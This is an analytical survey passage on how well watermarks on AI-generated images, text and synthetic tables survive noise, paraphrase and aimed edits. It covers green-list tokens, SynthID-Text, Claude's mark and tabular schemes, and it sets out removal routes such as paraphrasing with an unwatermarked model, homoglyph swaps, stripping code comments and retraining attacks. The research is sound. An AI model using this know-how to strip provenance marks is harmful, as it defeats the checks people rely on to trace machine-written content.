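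Stable Signature and StegaStamp resisted every aimed attack in the table. Stable Signature did better against these attacks than against plain noise, because the aimed changes were smaller and evidently pointed in directions that did not affect its extractor. If a substitute's direction had a cosine of only 0.1 with the real one, the change would still be 44 times as efficient as random noise, so the substitutes for these schemes must have learned almost nothing useful. *WAVES* suggests that they relied on different features from the real detectors.

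The evidence on StegaStamp conflicts, though. Saberi and colleagues lowered its AUROC to 0.92 with changes of up to 8/255, and to 0.49, about the same as guessing, with changes of up to 12/255, which may be visible. They trained their substitute detector on photographs with and without the watermark, and adding Gaussian noise to the training images made the attack work better on the real detector. An attack that fails with one substitute is therefore only weak evidence that the watermark would resist an attack with a better one.

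Regenerating an altered image can undo an aimed change if the change is small. With changes of 4/255, regenerating the images before testing them raised Tree-Ring's AUROC from 0.04 to 0.89. With changes of 12/255, the AUROC after regeneration was only 0.07.

### What a noise benchmark can show

Suppose a detector recognises a marked picture in 99.9% of trials, each with fresh noise of σ = 0.1 (a PSNR of 20 dB). This is an excellent result. For a linear detector, it implies that the picture's score is at least 3.09 × 0.1 = 0.31 above the threshold. An aimed change of that length moves each of the 196,608 values by less than a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The test shows only that aimed changes smaller than this can't remove the watermark. The true margin may be much larger, but a noise test that the detector passes easily can't measure it.

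Tests with random noise therefore show how well a watermark survives accidental damage, such as a grainy camera or a poor transmission, and attackers who know nothing about the detector. They can't show which scheme would best resist a better-informed attacker. In *WAVES*, for example, Tree-Ring beats Stable Signature by 11 percentage points under plain noise but loses by about 50 when the attacker has watermarked images from two users.

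How much protection secrecy gives depends on what the attacker can learn. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, prove that for their scheme an aimed change does no better than random noise $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The factor is $\sqrt{2}$ because the attacker may work out which half of the dimensions carries a given part of the evidence and put all the noise there, but can't find the directions that matter within that half. However, the guarantee covers changes in the starting noise, and doesn't limit how small a change to the pixels could cause them. With Tree-Ring's encoder, the two changes can differ greatly in size.

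The proof also allows the attacker to query the detector, but only before receiving the picture to be altered. Jiang and colleagues' attacker instead submits altered versions of one picture, choosing each query based on the last answer. Lee and Chang note that Google already lets the public check images for SynthID and has announced an interface for automated checks. A limit on queries would have to be very tight to stop someone who needs a few dozen answers about a single image.

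## How many words must change before a text watermark disappears?

Unlike a pixel value, a word can't change by an amount too small to notice. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) makes this point by calling text a very compressed medium, and allows only lookalike characters as an exception. As before, noise in text means random replacements, insertions and deletions, and ε is the share of tokens that change.

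### Counting green tokens

Many tests of text watermarks use the green-list scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, the scheme seeds a random number generator with a secret key and the $h$ preceding tokens. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The scheme then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green choice by $e^{\delta}$, or about 7.4 for δ = 2. As a result, the model usually picks a green token when several words would fit, but the bonus has little effect when only one does, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

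The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens $g$ among all $T$ tokens, and computes

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}} .$$

Kirchenbauer and colleagues classify a text as watermarked if $z$ exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.003%. They tested 200-token passages from a small model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. On average, 159.5 tokens were green, giving a z-score of 8.4, and the detector recognised 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few likely next tokens, such as text it had memorised.

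### What random edits leave behind

Suppose 75% of 200 tokens are green and γ = 0.5. The z-score is then (150 − 100)/√50, or 7.1. Now replace a random share ε of the tokens. A token still counts as evidence only if it is unchanged and the $h$ tokens before it are unchanged too, because the detector needs all of them to rebuild the right list. The chance of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^{h+1}$. Everywhere else the detector is in effect looking at a random token or a random list, and it finds green with probability γ, as in ordinary text. The surplus of green tokens shrinks by the same factor, so

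$$z(\varepsilon) \approx (1-\varepsilon)^{h+1}\, z(0).$$

| Share of tokens replaced | z-score of 200 tokens, h = 1 | Tokens needed for z = 4, h = 1 | z-score of 200 tokens, h = 4 | Tokens needed for z = 4, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.1 | 64 | 7.1 | 64 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 98 | 4.2 | 184 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 157 | 2.3 | about 600 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 267 | 1.2 | about 2,300 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1,024 | 0.2 | about 66,000 |

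These are averages, and individual passages vary by about one unit of $z$ in either direction. With $h$ = 1, the detector still detects the watermark in roughly 70% of passages after 20% of the tokens are replaced, and in 30% of passages after 30% are replaced. It misses half the passages when about 25% of the tokens are replaced. With $h$ = 4, it misses half at 11%. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold drops to 3.09 and those two replacement rates rise to 34% and 15%.

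Deleting or inserting tokens does slightly less damage than replacing them. Deleting a token removes one piece of evidence and disrupts the context of the next $h$ tokens, but it also shortens the text, so fewer uninformative tokens dilute the count. The z-score is multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^{h+1/2}$. Inserting a token keeps all the original tokens and only disrupts contexts. At 20% and $h$ = 1, the z-score is 5.1 after deletion and 5.2 after insertion, compared with 4.5 after replacement. Shuffling whole sentences does even less damage. If each sentence has 20 tokens, only the first $h$ lose their context, so the watermark retains 95% of its z-score with $h$ = 1 and 80% with $h$ = 4, although the argument may no longer make sense.

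A scheme with a single fixed green list ($h$ = 0) would be sturdier still, since 43% of the example passage would have to be replaced. But anyone who collects enough marked text can learn a fixed list by counting which words are unusually common. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that even with $h$ = 1 an outsider could work out many of the lists with conceivable effort, whereas a long context makes this hopeless. They suggest $h$ = 2 or 3 as a compromise, and also describe a variant that uses the key to pick one of the $h$ preceding tokens, so that only that token and the current one determine the colour. With $h$ = 4 and 20% replacement, this variant would keep about 57% of the z-score, compared with 33% for the plain scheme.

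Aiming the edits helps much less in text than in images. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a passage of 1,000 tokens, all green, and an attacker who knows the green and red lists. Each well-chosen replacement can turn two tokens red, the new one and its neighbour, so 200 replacements create 400 red tokens and still leave a z-score of 6.3. About 220 replacements would bring it down to 4, compared with about 640 if they were random. Aimed edits are about three times as efficient as random ones here, while an aimed change to the example picture was 443 times as efficient as random noise. Each token counts only once towards the score, so no single edit can lower it much more than an average edit does.

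### Length and clumping

The z-score grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a longer passage can make up for edits. Among 1,000 tokens, again 75% green, half must change before the average z-score falls to 4 with $h$ = 1, and 24% with $h$ = 4. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, argue that robustness is best stated as the amount of text a detector needs. If green tokens remain more common than chance by a fraction $r$, the number needed for a given $z$ is

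$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\gamma r^2} .$$

Even after heavy editing, a text mark can be detected in a long enough text if some surplus survives. The faint pattern across a picture behaves the same way. A mark in narrow bins is different, because a little more noise multiplies the number of cells needed by trillions. The length of text needed depends heavily on $h$. At 50% replacement, according to the table, it is about two pages with $h$ = 1 and a short novel with $h$ = 4.

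The formula assumes that edits are spread evenly across the text, but real editors tend to rewrite one paragraph and leave the next alone. If the 30% of changed tokens form a single block, almost all the other tokens keep their context, and the z-score of the example passage is about 4.9 instead of 3.5. A detector that searches for the highest-scoring stretch can reach 5.9, the z-score of the 140 untouched tokens alone.

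Kirchenbauer and colleagues built such a detector, called WinMax, which searches for the run of tokens with the highest z-score. It is mainly useful when someone pastes marked text into a longer document. With 150 marked tokens in a document of 600, at the example's 75% green, the whole document scores only 3.1 but the marked part scores 6.1. Every additional window searched is another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise. In their pasting tests, with 150 marked tokens in a 600-token human passage, the AUROC stayed above 0.95.

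### Edits in practice

In an earlier paper, the same team measured replacement directly. They masked random words in 500 marked passages of 200 tokens each and had a small language model fill each gap with a different word that suited the context. Changing 10% of the words lowered the AUROC by only 0.01. Changing 30% weakened the mark much more but tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording. The decay formula fits these results. From the measured average z-score of 8.4, it predicts 6.8 after 10% replacement and 4.1, roughly the threshold, after 30%.

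This noise does the least damage to the text when the replacement words suit their context. If the words are instead drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, a 20-token sentence has a 12% chance of staying unchanged at ε = 10% and a 1% chance at ε = 20%. An attacker who replaces a quarter of the tokens this way, as the example with $h$ = 1 requires, leaves nonsense in almost every sentence. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, replaced between 10% and 40% of the tokens with random ones and found that detection worsened steadily. They note that the attack takes almost no resources to carry out but significantly degrades the text.

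Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *WaterSearch*, went up to much higher rates. Their own scheme writes several versions of each chunk of text with different random seeds and keeps the one that best combines quality with a strong mark. Its detector tests each chunk separately and then pools the evidence, so a badly damaged chunk does less harm to the rest. These are the shares of marked passages that the detectors recognised at a false positive rate of about 1%:

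| Nominal share of edits | Random insertion, green list | Synonym swaps, green list | Synonym swaps, WaterSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.5% | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| 80% | 84.3% | 67.0% | 72.9% |

The mark was still detected about two times out of three when the replacement rate was set to 80%, but probably fewer than 80% of the words changed. Lin and colleagues made these edits with an open-source toolkit called MarkLLM. *SLAM* (2026), a paper on another text watermark, uses the same toolkit and explains that it keeps the original word whenever its dictionary has no synonym. A nominal rate of 30% therefore changes substantially fewer than 30% of the words. Words like "the" and "of" have no synonyms, so they stay the same at every rate. This may be why detection of the green-list mark falls to 64.0% at a nominal rate of 60% and then stops falling.

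The strength of the mark probably also helps it survive editing. In their main comparison, Lin and colleagues gave green tokens a bonus of δ = 10 or more for most models, which multiplies the odds of a green choice by at least 22,000. A bonus this large creates a strong signal, but it also harms the text before anyone edits it. In their examples, the plain green-list scheme produced repetitive passages.

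Word swaps that look sensible can also reduce quality more than the substitution rate suggests. *SLAM* compared dictionary synonyms with replacements from a language model, which had to supply a different word for 30% of the longer words. The language model's replacements lowered an automatic quality score more than the dictionary's did. *SLAM* attributes this to the language model having no option to leave a word unchanged. Comparisons between papers that report "30% synonym substitution" are therefore unreliable unless the papers also report how many words changed.

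Newer measurements also show that a high summary score doesn't guarantee a usable detector. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a watermark of the same name, reports that after synonym replacement most schemes kept an AUROC above 0.95 if the passages were long enough, but their true positive rates differed considerably. One scheme failed outright because it hides a cryptographic signature in the text, and a few wrong bits make the signature invalid unless the designer adds error correction.

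All these results depend on how much choice the model had over its next word. Models trained to follow instructions are often quite sure of theirs. Bahri and Wieting tested one such model, Google's Gemma, and kept only 100 tokens of each answer. Before any editing, the green-list detector with δ = 2 was right about 81% of the time on an even mix of marked and human answers. A scheme designed to resist edits did worse, at 61%. It takes its randomness from a secret list instead of the preceding words, so changing one word does not disrupt the check on the next. That helps little when the watermark signal is so weak to begin with. By the formula, a 200-token passage with 60% green tokens has a z-score of 2.8 and fails the test even without noise.

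Combining the watermark with a different kind of evidence can improve detection. Bahri and Wieting trained a classifier to recognise the model's general style and merged its score with the watermark's. On unedited text, this raised correct detection from 90.4% for one watermarking scheme alone to 98.3%, and the combination outperformed either method at every level of random replacement. They calibrated it on text with the same kind of damage, so an operator who doesn't know how a passage has been altered should expect somewhat weaker results. Detectors that measure how probable the wording is became much less accurate under this noise, because one absurd word can make a whole passage look unlike a model's work.

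### Spelling the same word with different characters

Goedecke's exception is the closest thing text has to invisible noise. Some characters from different alphabets look identical, and zero-width characters don't show at all. Swapping a Latin "i" for its Cyrillic lookalike changes the tokens without changing how the page looks. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "Lighthouse" goes from two tokens to nine when two of its letters are swapped this way. For detection, that amounts to a replacement and several insertions at once, and a modest number of such words could hide a green-list mark.

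The detector's operator can undo this noise completely, however, by converting look-alike letters to their standard forms and removing zero-width characters before counting, which restores the original tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that such changes pose no serious threat to a carefully built detector. The altered text is also less useful than it looks, since a search for "Lighthouse" may no longer find the word. Ordinary misspellings are harder to reverse automatically, but enough of them to weaken the watermark would make the text look careless.

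### Why paraphrase succeeds where noise fails

Random edits change words without regard to meaning, so making enough of them to remove a watermark also ruins the sentence. Paraphrasing changes most of the words together but keeps the meaning, much like regenerating an image. One proposed defense is to embed the watermark in a sentence's meaning instead of its wording.

How much of a watermark survives paraphrasing depends on how much of the original wording the paraphraser reuses. A green-list watermark with $h$ = 1 persists in every pair of neighbouring tokens that reappears, including pairs inside long words and names. With $h$ = 4, a run of five tokens must reappear intact. In their second paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used $h$ = 1 and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a specialised paraphrasing model called Dipper rewrite watermarked passages. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and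 above 0.9 at 600, and they conclude that the watermark remains detectable after paraphrase.

Results from later studies seem far worse for watermarks. When Bahri and Wieting used a one-line instruction to have Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrase the text, the watermark detectors performed near chance. Lin and colleagues tested two paraphrasers and found that 79% of the green-list marks were still detectable after Pegasus and 10% after Parrot. *VOW* reports a true positive rate below 10% for its own scheme after rewriting by either GPT-3.5 or the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, at every context length tested.

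Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 means that the detector finds only about 5% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and an AUROC of 0.9 means about 10%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' results are then no better than the later ones for anyone who needs to avoid false accusations. The bell-curve assumption may underestimate detection, since a paraphraser that copies some passages closely and rewrites others would leave a minority of texts with very high scores.

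The AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a separation of about 1.5. To reduce the 200-token example to that separation with $h$ = 1, an attacker would have to replace about 54% of the tokens at random, which would leave no sentence readable. A paraphrase weakens the watermark as much but leaves a text that the attacker can use.

People seem to rewrite less thoroughly than models. In the same study, volunteers rewrote marked text to remove the watermark, but it was still usually detectable after about 800 tokens, even at a false positive rate of 0.001%. By the formula for $T$, with γ = 0.25, detection at that length and rate needs only about 32% green tokens, compared with 25% expected by chance. The volunteers had probably kept many phrases. Eight hundred tokens is roughly 600 English words, so this result applies to an essay but not to a product review. Machine paraphrasers also tend to shorten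 text, which lowers the z-score further. GPT-3.5 cut 600-token passages to about 300 tokens on average.

### SynthID-Text and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the method behind Claude's mark, replaces the green list with a tournament. The model draws many candidates for the next token, so a likely word appears among them many times. In each round, every candidate gets a pseudorandom score based on the key and the preceding tokens, and the candidate with the higher score in each pair advances until one is left. The detector recomputes the scores for the words in a text and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. When one word is nearly certain, almost all the candidates are that word, so the tournament has little effect. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, the 2024 *Nature* paper that introduced the method, reports that user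 ratings across about 20 million Gemini responses showed no loss of text quality.

Edits weaken this mark as they weaken a green list, because changing a word randomises its own score and those of the next $h$ words. In a reference version with $h$ = 4, replacing 10% of the tokens would leave about 59% of the signal, and replacing 20% would leave about 33%.

Whether these figures apply to Claude is unknown. Anthropic says only that the choice depends on the key and "a few words that come before". In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to study Claude's watermark without the key or access to the detector. A published test for watermarks found none in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a clear shift in Claude Fable 5.1's word choices, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because the model had refused many of the requests. An auditor who can't confirm the watermark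 without the detector can't measure how many edits it survives, and Anthropic has not published such figures.

The statement that the mark probably survives light editing but not a complete rewrite agrees with the arithmetic. According to Anthropic's help page, detection can also fail if the text is heavily edited, paraphrased, translated or mixed with other writing, or if the passage is very short. A translation made by Claude carries a new mark, since Claude chose every word of it.

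When Claude proofreads someone's writing, most of the text is unmarked from the start. If it changes 20 of 500 tokens, at most those 20 can carry evidence of the watermark. If 75% of them were green-list tokens, they would add less than half a unit to the text's z-score. Code also leaves little room for a watermark, since most of it has to be exact. Anthropic says that the mark can act on arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. Deleting the comments would then remove much of the evidence without affecting what the program does, so code is one of the few cases where a text watermark may be removed with almost no loss of usefulness.

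### What surviving an edit proves

A watermark that survives edits also survives edits that change what the text says. In *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024), GPT-4 changed fewer than three words of each marked passage to make it false or reverse its meaning. More than 94% of the results still had a z-score above 4. The team read a sample of 100, and 92 were fluent and wrong. A positive test is therefore weak evidence that the model wrote the claim a reader objects to. Adding a single "not" can change the meaning more than 10% random replacement does, and it barely changes the z-score.

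Some people question whether losing the watermark in a full rewrite is a failure. Anthropic calls it arguable whether such a text still counts as AI-generated, and Goedecke says the same of a rewrite by hand. Bahri and Wieting acknowledge the argument but test paraphrase anyway. The argument is good when a person has reworked every sentence, but much weaker when a second model does the rewriting, because the result is still machine-written and the first model still supplied its content. A teacher or an editor who wants to know whether a person wrote the text would hardly care which model chose the final wording.

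Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in 2023 that an attacker with an equally good unwatermarked model would not need the watermarked one, and that using a weaker one to reword the text would make it worse. Goedecke replies that a relatively weak model is enough for a paraphrase. That seems right for most prose, since rewording a finished argument is easier than producing it. The paraphrasing model does have to be unwatermarked, or its own watermark will replace the old one.

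Removal tools appeared after Anthropic's announcement, and Gizmodo reports that one open-source project collected more than 15,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), these tools often strip only metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark contains no hidden characters, so such a tool changes none of the words that carry it. The developer of one tool admitted that the rewriting it would need was not yet working. When the tools appeared, nobody could check whether they worked, because Anthropic had not released a detector. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains that a real remover is harder to build because it can't identify which words carry the mark. It therefore has to change many of them, which may make the text worse.

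## When does noise erase a watermark in a data table and leave the data useful?

Organisations often sell or share synthetic tables, which a generative model produces to resemble real records of patients, customers or transactions without copying any of them. Buyers can easily duplicate such a table. *TableMark* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an owner who sells each buyer a differently marked copy, so that the mark in a resold table identifies who leaked it. *Adaptive and Robust Watermark for Generative Tabular Data* (Ngo, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small hospital that trains a model on shared records and wants to check that those records come from real patients.

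Someone who wants to resell a table has to keep it useful. Averages, correlations and trained models must hold up, and none of these depends on the fourth decimal of a cell. The cost of noise is also easier to calculate for tables than for pictures or text. If someone adds independent noise to two columns, with a standard deviation that is a fraction $r$ of each column's own, a correlation ρ between them shrinks to

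$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{1+r^2}.$$

Averages stay unbiased but become less certain, as if the number of rows had shrunk by the same factor.

| Noise, as a share of the column's standard deviation | A correlation of 0.80 becomes | An average over 10,000 rows is as precise as one over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7999 | 9,999 rows |
| 10% | 0.79 | 9,901 rows |
| 20% | 0.77 | 9,615 rows |
| 50% | 0.64 | 8,000 rows |
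| 100% | 0.40 | 5,000 rows |
| 316% (a variance of 10 on data of variance 1) | 0.07 | 909 rows |

Models trained on the noisy table usually perform worse too, because noise weakens the relationships they learn, but how much worse depends on the table and the task. An attacker can add 10% noise with little loss of usefulness, but 100% noise ruins the table for most purposes.

### Green intervals and noise with a variance of 10

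He et al. hide their watermark by moving values into narrow green intervals, so noise a few intervals wide should erase it. Yet they report that the mark survives noise with a variance of 10 on data with a variance of about 1. If that noise had reached every cell, it should have erased the mark.

The tables had 5,000 rows and 100 columns, with intervals 0.0005 wide, and the noise went into 50%, 75%, 90% or 95% of the cells. Even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of 0.032, or 63 intervals, so raising the variance to 10 should make almost no difference to the watermark in a noisy cell. The evidence of the watermark comes from the cells that the noise missed. At 95%, each column keeps about 250 untouched green cells, which give it an average z-score of √5,000 × 0.05, or 3.5. The detector squares the columns' z-scores and adds them up (a chi-square test). Unmarked tables score about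 100 on average, and only one in 200 exceeds 140, but the untouched cells alone raise a marked table's score to about 1,350.

By the same calculation, an attacker has to hit about 99% of the cells before the detector misses half of the tables. That is no real obstacle, since adding noise to every cell is no harder than adding it to 95%. The robustness theorem of He and colleagues guarantees detection for a table of this size only while the noise reaches less than about 95% of the cells. Ngo and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own variant. For a single column of 5,000 cells and a false positive rate of 0.1%, wide noise must reach about 96% of the cells. Even an attack that pushed every cell it touched out of the green would need to reach 48% of them.

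He and colleagues also tested tables with only one marked column out of 100. The untouched cells alone should give an AUROC of about 0.98 when noise hits 90% of the cells and 0.72 when it hits 95%. With noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 10, they measured 0.97, 0.99 and 0.87 at 90%. At 95%, they measured 0.78, 0.85 and 0.69. These values match the expected ones fairly well, but with a variance of 0.001 the team reports 1.00 at both shares, and the untouched cells don't explain that result at 95%.

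Their test on generated versions of six public datasets used more realistic noise, at 1% of each column's standard deviation, but again left 5% of the cells unchanged. The AUROC was at least 0.999 throughout. The smallest table had 3,096 rows and five columns, and its unchanged cells alone would give an AUROC of about 0.998. He and colleagues trained models on the marked tables but not on the noisy ones. The mark had almost no effect on the models' scores, with the largest drop from 0.575 to 0.554, and adding 1% noise to every cell would hardly lower them more.

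Two teams have tested stronger attacks on the green-interval mark. Che, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *RaMark*, added noise to every value and found that detection fell rapidly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data*, measured the mark's z-score on five tables of 5,000 rows. It ranged from 17 to 172 before Gaussian noise was added and was practically zero afterwards. The noise must have reached nearly every cell, because sparing even 5% of them would have left the score of 172 at about 9. Both teams were promoting their own schemes, but their results agree with each other and with the arithmetic.

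Rounding can do the same damage without any randomness. In He and colleagues' scheme, each pair of neighbouring intervals is 0.001 wide and contains one green interval. Truncating values to three decimals moves everything in a pair to the same point, so the result no longer shows which interval a value came from, and no value moves by more than 0.001. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, truncation lowered the z-score from 172 to 15 on one table and from 123 to 28 on another, but had no effect on two others, presumably because most of their values were whole numbers.

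Wider intervals help the watermark survive rounding but change the data more. Ngo and colleagues derive this trade-off for their variant, which marks one column of each pair and uses the other to set the colours. They report that their variant withstands added noise better than He and colleagues' scheme but is weaker against attacks on the whole table.

### Paying for resistance with larger changes

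A designer can make the watermark's changes as large as the noise it has to survive. *TabularMark* (2024) picks certain cells, divides the possible offsets into two groups, and shifts each cell's value by an offset from one chosen group. The detector needs the original table so that it can match the rows, subtract the original values, and test whether the differences fall into the chosen group more often than expected by chance.

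In a simple version, the owner raises 400 cells by 20% of the column's standard deviation, and the detector counts how many lie above their original values. The z-score is 20 with no noise, 19 after noise of 10%, about 14 after noise of 20% and about 3 after noise of 100%. If the owner had raised the cells by only 1%, noise of 10% would lower the z-score to 1.6.

Xia and colleagues argue that TabularMark makes data less useful because it has to change a moderate share of the cells by large amounts to be robust. In a column of blood pressures with a standard deviation of 15 points, an offset of 20% of the standard deviation changes a patient's reading by 3 points. The effect on averages and correlations is small if the owner marks few cells and grows with the number marked, but anyone who relies on individual records faces the full error in each marked cell. Categories are harder to mark without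 harming the data, since even the smallest change to a postcode or a diagnosis produces a different one.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, TabularMark lowered the score of trained models by at most 0.005, but Gaussian noise reduced its z-score from between 17 and 24 to less than 3 on all five tables. This is probably because the offsets added to the cells, or the zones into which the scheme sorts those offsets, were small compared with the noise. The owner can make the watermark more resistant by changing the cell values more.

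A scheme that marks every observation can distort the data more. For its own scheme, *Observation-Level Watermarking and Detection for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a correlation between marked and unmarked values of about 0.96 for data that follow a bell curve, which is what independent noise of 29% would produce. The correlation is about 0.88 for exponentially distributed data, equivalent to noise of 54%. For a column of fair coin flips it is 0.68, which means that the mark changes roughly one value in six. In all three cases, the mark itself damages the data more than an attacker adding noise of 10% or 20% would.

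### Counting rows instead of changing cells

TableMark, a scheme by Xia and colleagues, puts the watermark in the sizes of groups of rows. It sorts the original table's rows into clusters of similar records and uses a secret key to pair up some of the clusters. Each pair carries one bit, which is 0 if the left cluster has at least as many rows as the right one and 1 otherwise. A generative model then produces a new table with the required number of rows in each cluster. The scheme doesn't alter individual records to carry the mark. To read the bits, the owner sorts the suspect table's rows into the same clusters and compares the sizes within each pair.

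Noise affects the watermark only when it pushes a row across a cluster boundary, and the crossings partly cancel. Suppose a pair of clusters has 110 and 90 rows, and noise moves 10% of the rows out of each cluster and about 10 others into each. The gap of 20 shrinks to 18 on average, give or take 6, so the bit flips about 0.2% of the time. Deleting half of all rows at random leaves a gap of about 10, give or take 7, and flips the bit 8% of the time. TableMark tolerates a few wrong bits when it matches a message to a buyer, but this raises the false positive rate.

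This calculation assumes that arrivals are spread evenly. Strong noise also tends to push rows from crowded clusters into sparse ones, which could flip more bits. A wider gap gives more protection but distorts the table's proportions further, and Xia and colleagues let the owner choose the width. They criticise FreqyWM, an earlier scheme that also marks a table's statistics, for restricting its changes so tightly that the mark becomes weak. They report that TableMark clearly outperforms earlier schemes, but this result comes from their own tests, and neither Che and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included TableMark in their comparisons.

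### Marks spread across a whole row

TAB-DRW, the scheme that Zhao and colleagues propose, spreads each piece of evidence over all the columns of a row. It first rescales the columns so that they have similar shapes and a standard deviation of 1. It then treats the $p$ values $x_0,\dots,x_{p-1}$ of a row as a short signal and computes its frequency components,

$$y_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}} \sum_{n=0}^{p-1} x_n e^{-2\pi i t n/p}.$$

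Each component has a real and an imaginary part. A secret bit determines whether the imaginary part should be positive or negative. If the sign is wrong, the scheme flips it and, at the usual setting, halves the size of the imaginary part. To limit the damage, it does this only for the smaller half of the imaginary parts in each row. The detector recomputes the components and counts how many signs match the bits.

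The key selects some columns, and the scheme ranks the rows by the sum of their values in those columns. A row's rank determines its bits. A small change to the values usually leaves the rank nearly the same, and neighbouring ranks have nearly the same bits.

An imaginary part varies about as much from row to row as the data do, so noise has to be comparable to the data to flip its sign in many rows. For 1,000 rows and 11 independent columns, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the expected z-score is at least 30 with noise of 10%, 15 with noise of 50% and 7 with noise of 100%. Noise of 100% also reduces a correlation of 0.80 to 0.40. Their formula does not account for wrong bits, which noise can also cause by changing a row's rank, so the real scores may be lower.

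They compared TAB-DRW with four other schemes. TabWak hides its mark in the starting noise of a diffusion model, as Tree-Ring does for images. MUSE has the generator produce several candidates for each row and keeps the one with the highest secret score. The tables hold census records (Adult), telescope readings (Magic), online shopping sessions (Shoppers), credit-card customers (Default) and measurements of beans (Drybean). These are average z-scores for 5,000 rows, before and after Gaussian noise, with the largest loss that the mark alone caused in the score of a trained model:

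| Scheme | Adult | Magic | Shoppers | Default | Drybean | Largest loss from the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green intervals | 16.5 → 0 | 172 → 0 | 39.1 → 0 | 27.1 → 0 | 123 → 0 | 0.010 |
| TabularMark | 22.5 → 2.8 | 22.0 → 0 | 22.9 → 1.5 | 23.9 → 0 | 17.3 → 0 | 0.005 |
| TabWak | 15.7 → 0.9 | 19.8 → 18.0 | 10.4 → 0 | 23.6 → 23.0 | 17.8 → 14.1 | 0.031 |
| MUSE | 14.8 → 12.8 | 35.3 → 16.0 | 28.8 → 23.6 | 34.4 → 19.8 | 31.4 → 6.2 | 0.007 |
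| TAB-DRW | 29.6 → 20.4 | 61.4 → 46.2 | 40.7 → 39.7 | 35.8 → 30.0 | 85.1 → 31.1 | 0.011 |

At a threshold of 6, TAB-DRW and MUSE survive the noise on all five tables, and TabWak survives it on three. The green intervals give some of the highest scores before the noise and the lowest after it, so a strong signal in clean data is little evidence of robustness.

TabWak's results are the most uneven. Its detector has to run the diffusion model backwards, and errors in that step can hide the mark. Che and colleagues found that TabWak held up comparatively well under noise, but both of their tables contain only continuous numbers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it failed on Adult and Shoppers, two tables that mix numbers with categories. Deleting columns also lowered its z-score on Drybean to zero.

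TAB-DRW's watermark weakens more when columns or single cells are missing than when rows are deleted or the table is truncated. On the Magic dataset, deleting columns lowered its z-score from 61 to 17, while truncation lowered it to 53 and row deletion to 58. The watermarking also changes some categories. In synthetic census tables of 5,000 rows, it switched about 30 people between male and female. This hardly affects a model trained on the data, and the people aren't real, but a user who looks at single records might object.

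Zhao and colleagues also tested their own scheme against an attacker who knows everything about the method except the key. This attacker can guess a key and delete a block of rows with neighbouring ranks, which disturbs the ranking more than random deletion does. Deleting half of the rows this way lowered the z-score on Magic to 28, whereas losing half the evidence alone would leave about 43. Marking the table again with ten other keys lowered it to 29, but also damaged the data noticeably. The lowest average in either test was 15, on Default. Since the z-score grows with the square root of the number of rows, the same attack on a table of 500 rows would leave about 5, below the threshold. In the comparisons discussed here, no rival team tested TAB-DRW.

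### Does a mark in the distribution last as long as the data are useful?

An attacker can also train a new generative model on the marked table and sell what it produces. Che and colleagues call this a retraining attack, and it resembles regenerating an image. The new rows follow the overall pattern of the old ones but share none of their exact values, so the attack erases a mark placed in narrow intervals or chosen cells.

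RaMark, a scheme by Che and colleagues, builds the watermark into the distribution of the data. A secret key defines two directions in the space of columns, so every row has a position along each. The detector sorts the rows into bins along one direction and averages their positions along the other in each bin. In a marked table, these averages follow a sine wave with a secret frequency. A diffusion model produces the wave by nudging each row towards it during generation. Che and colleagues argue that a copy must keep the data's distribution to stay useful, and that doing so preserves the wave.

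They tested this on two tables. For a fair comparison, they made every scheme's mark as strong as possible without lowering the score of a trained model by more than 1%. On the House table, a model trained on marked data explained 61% of the variation in house prices. After retraining, the results were:

| Generator used by the attacker | Variation explained after retraining | AUROC for RaMark | Best AUROC of seven other schemes |
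|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM | 59.8% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| TabDiff | 59.0% | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | 48.1% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| TVAE | 47.0% | 0.79 | 0.56 |

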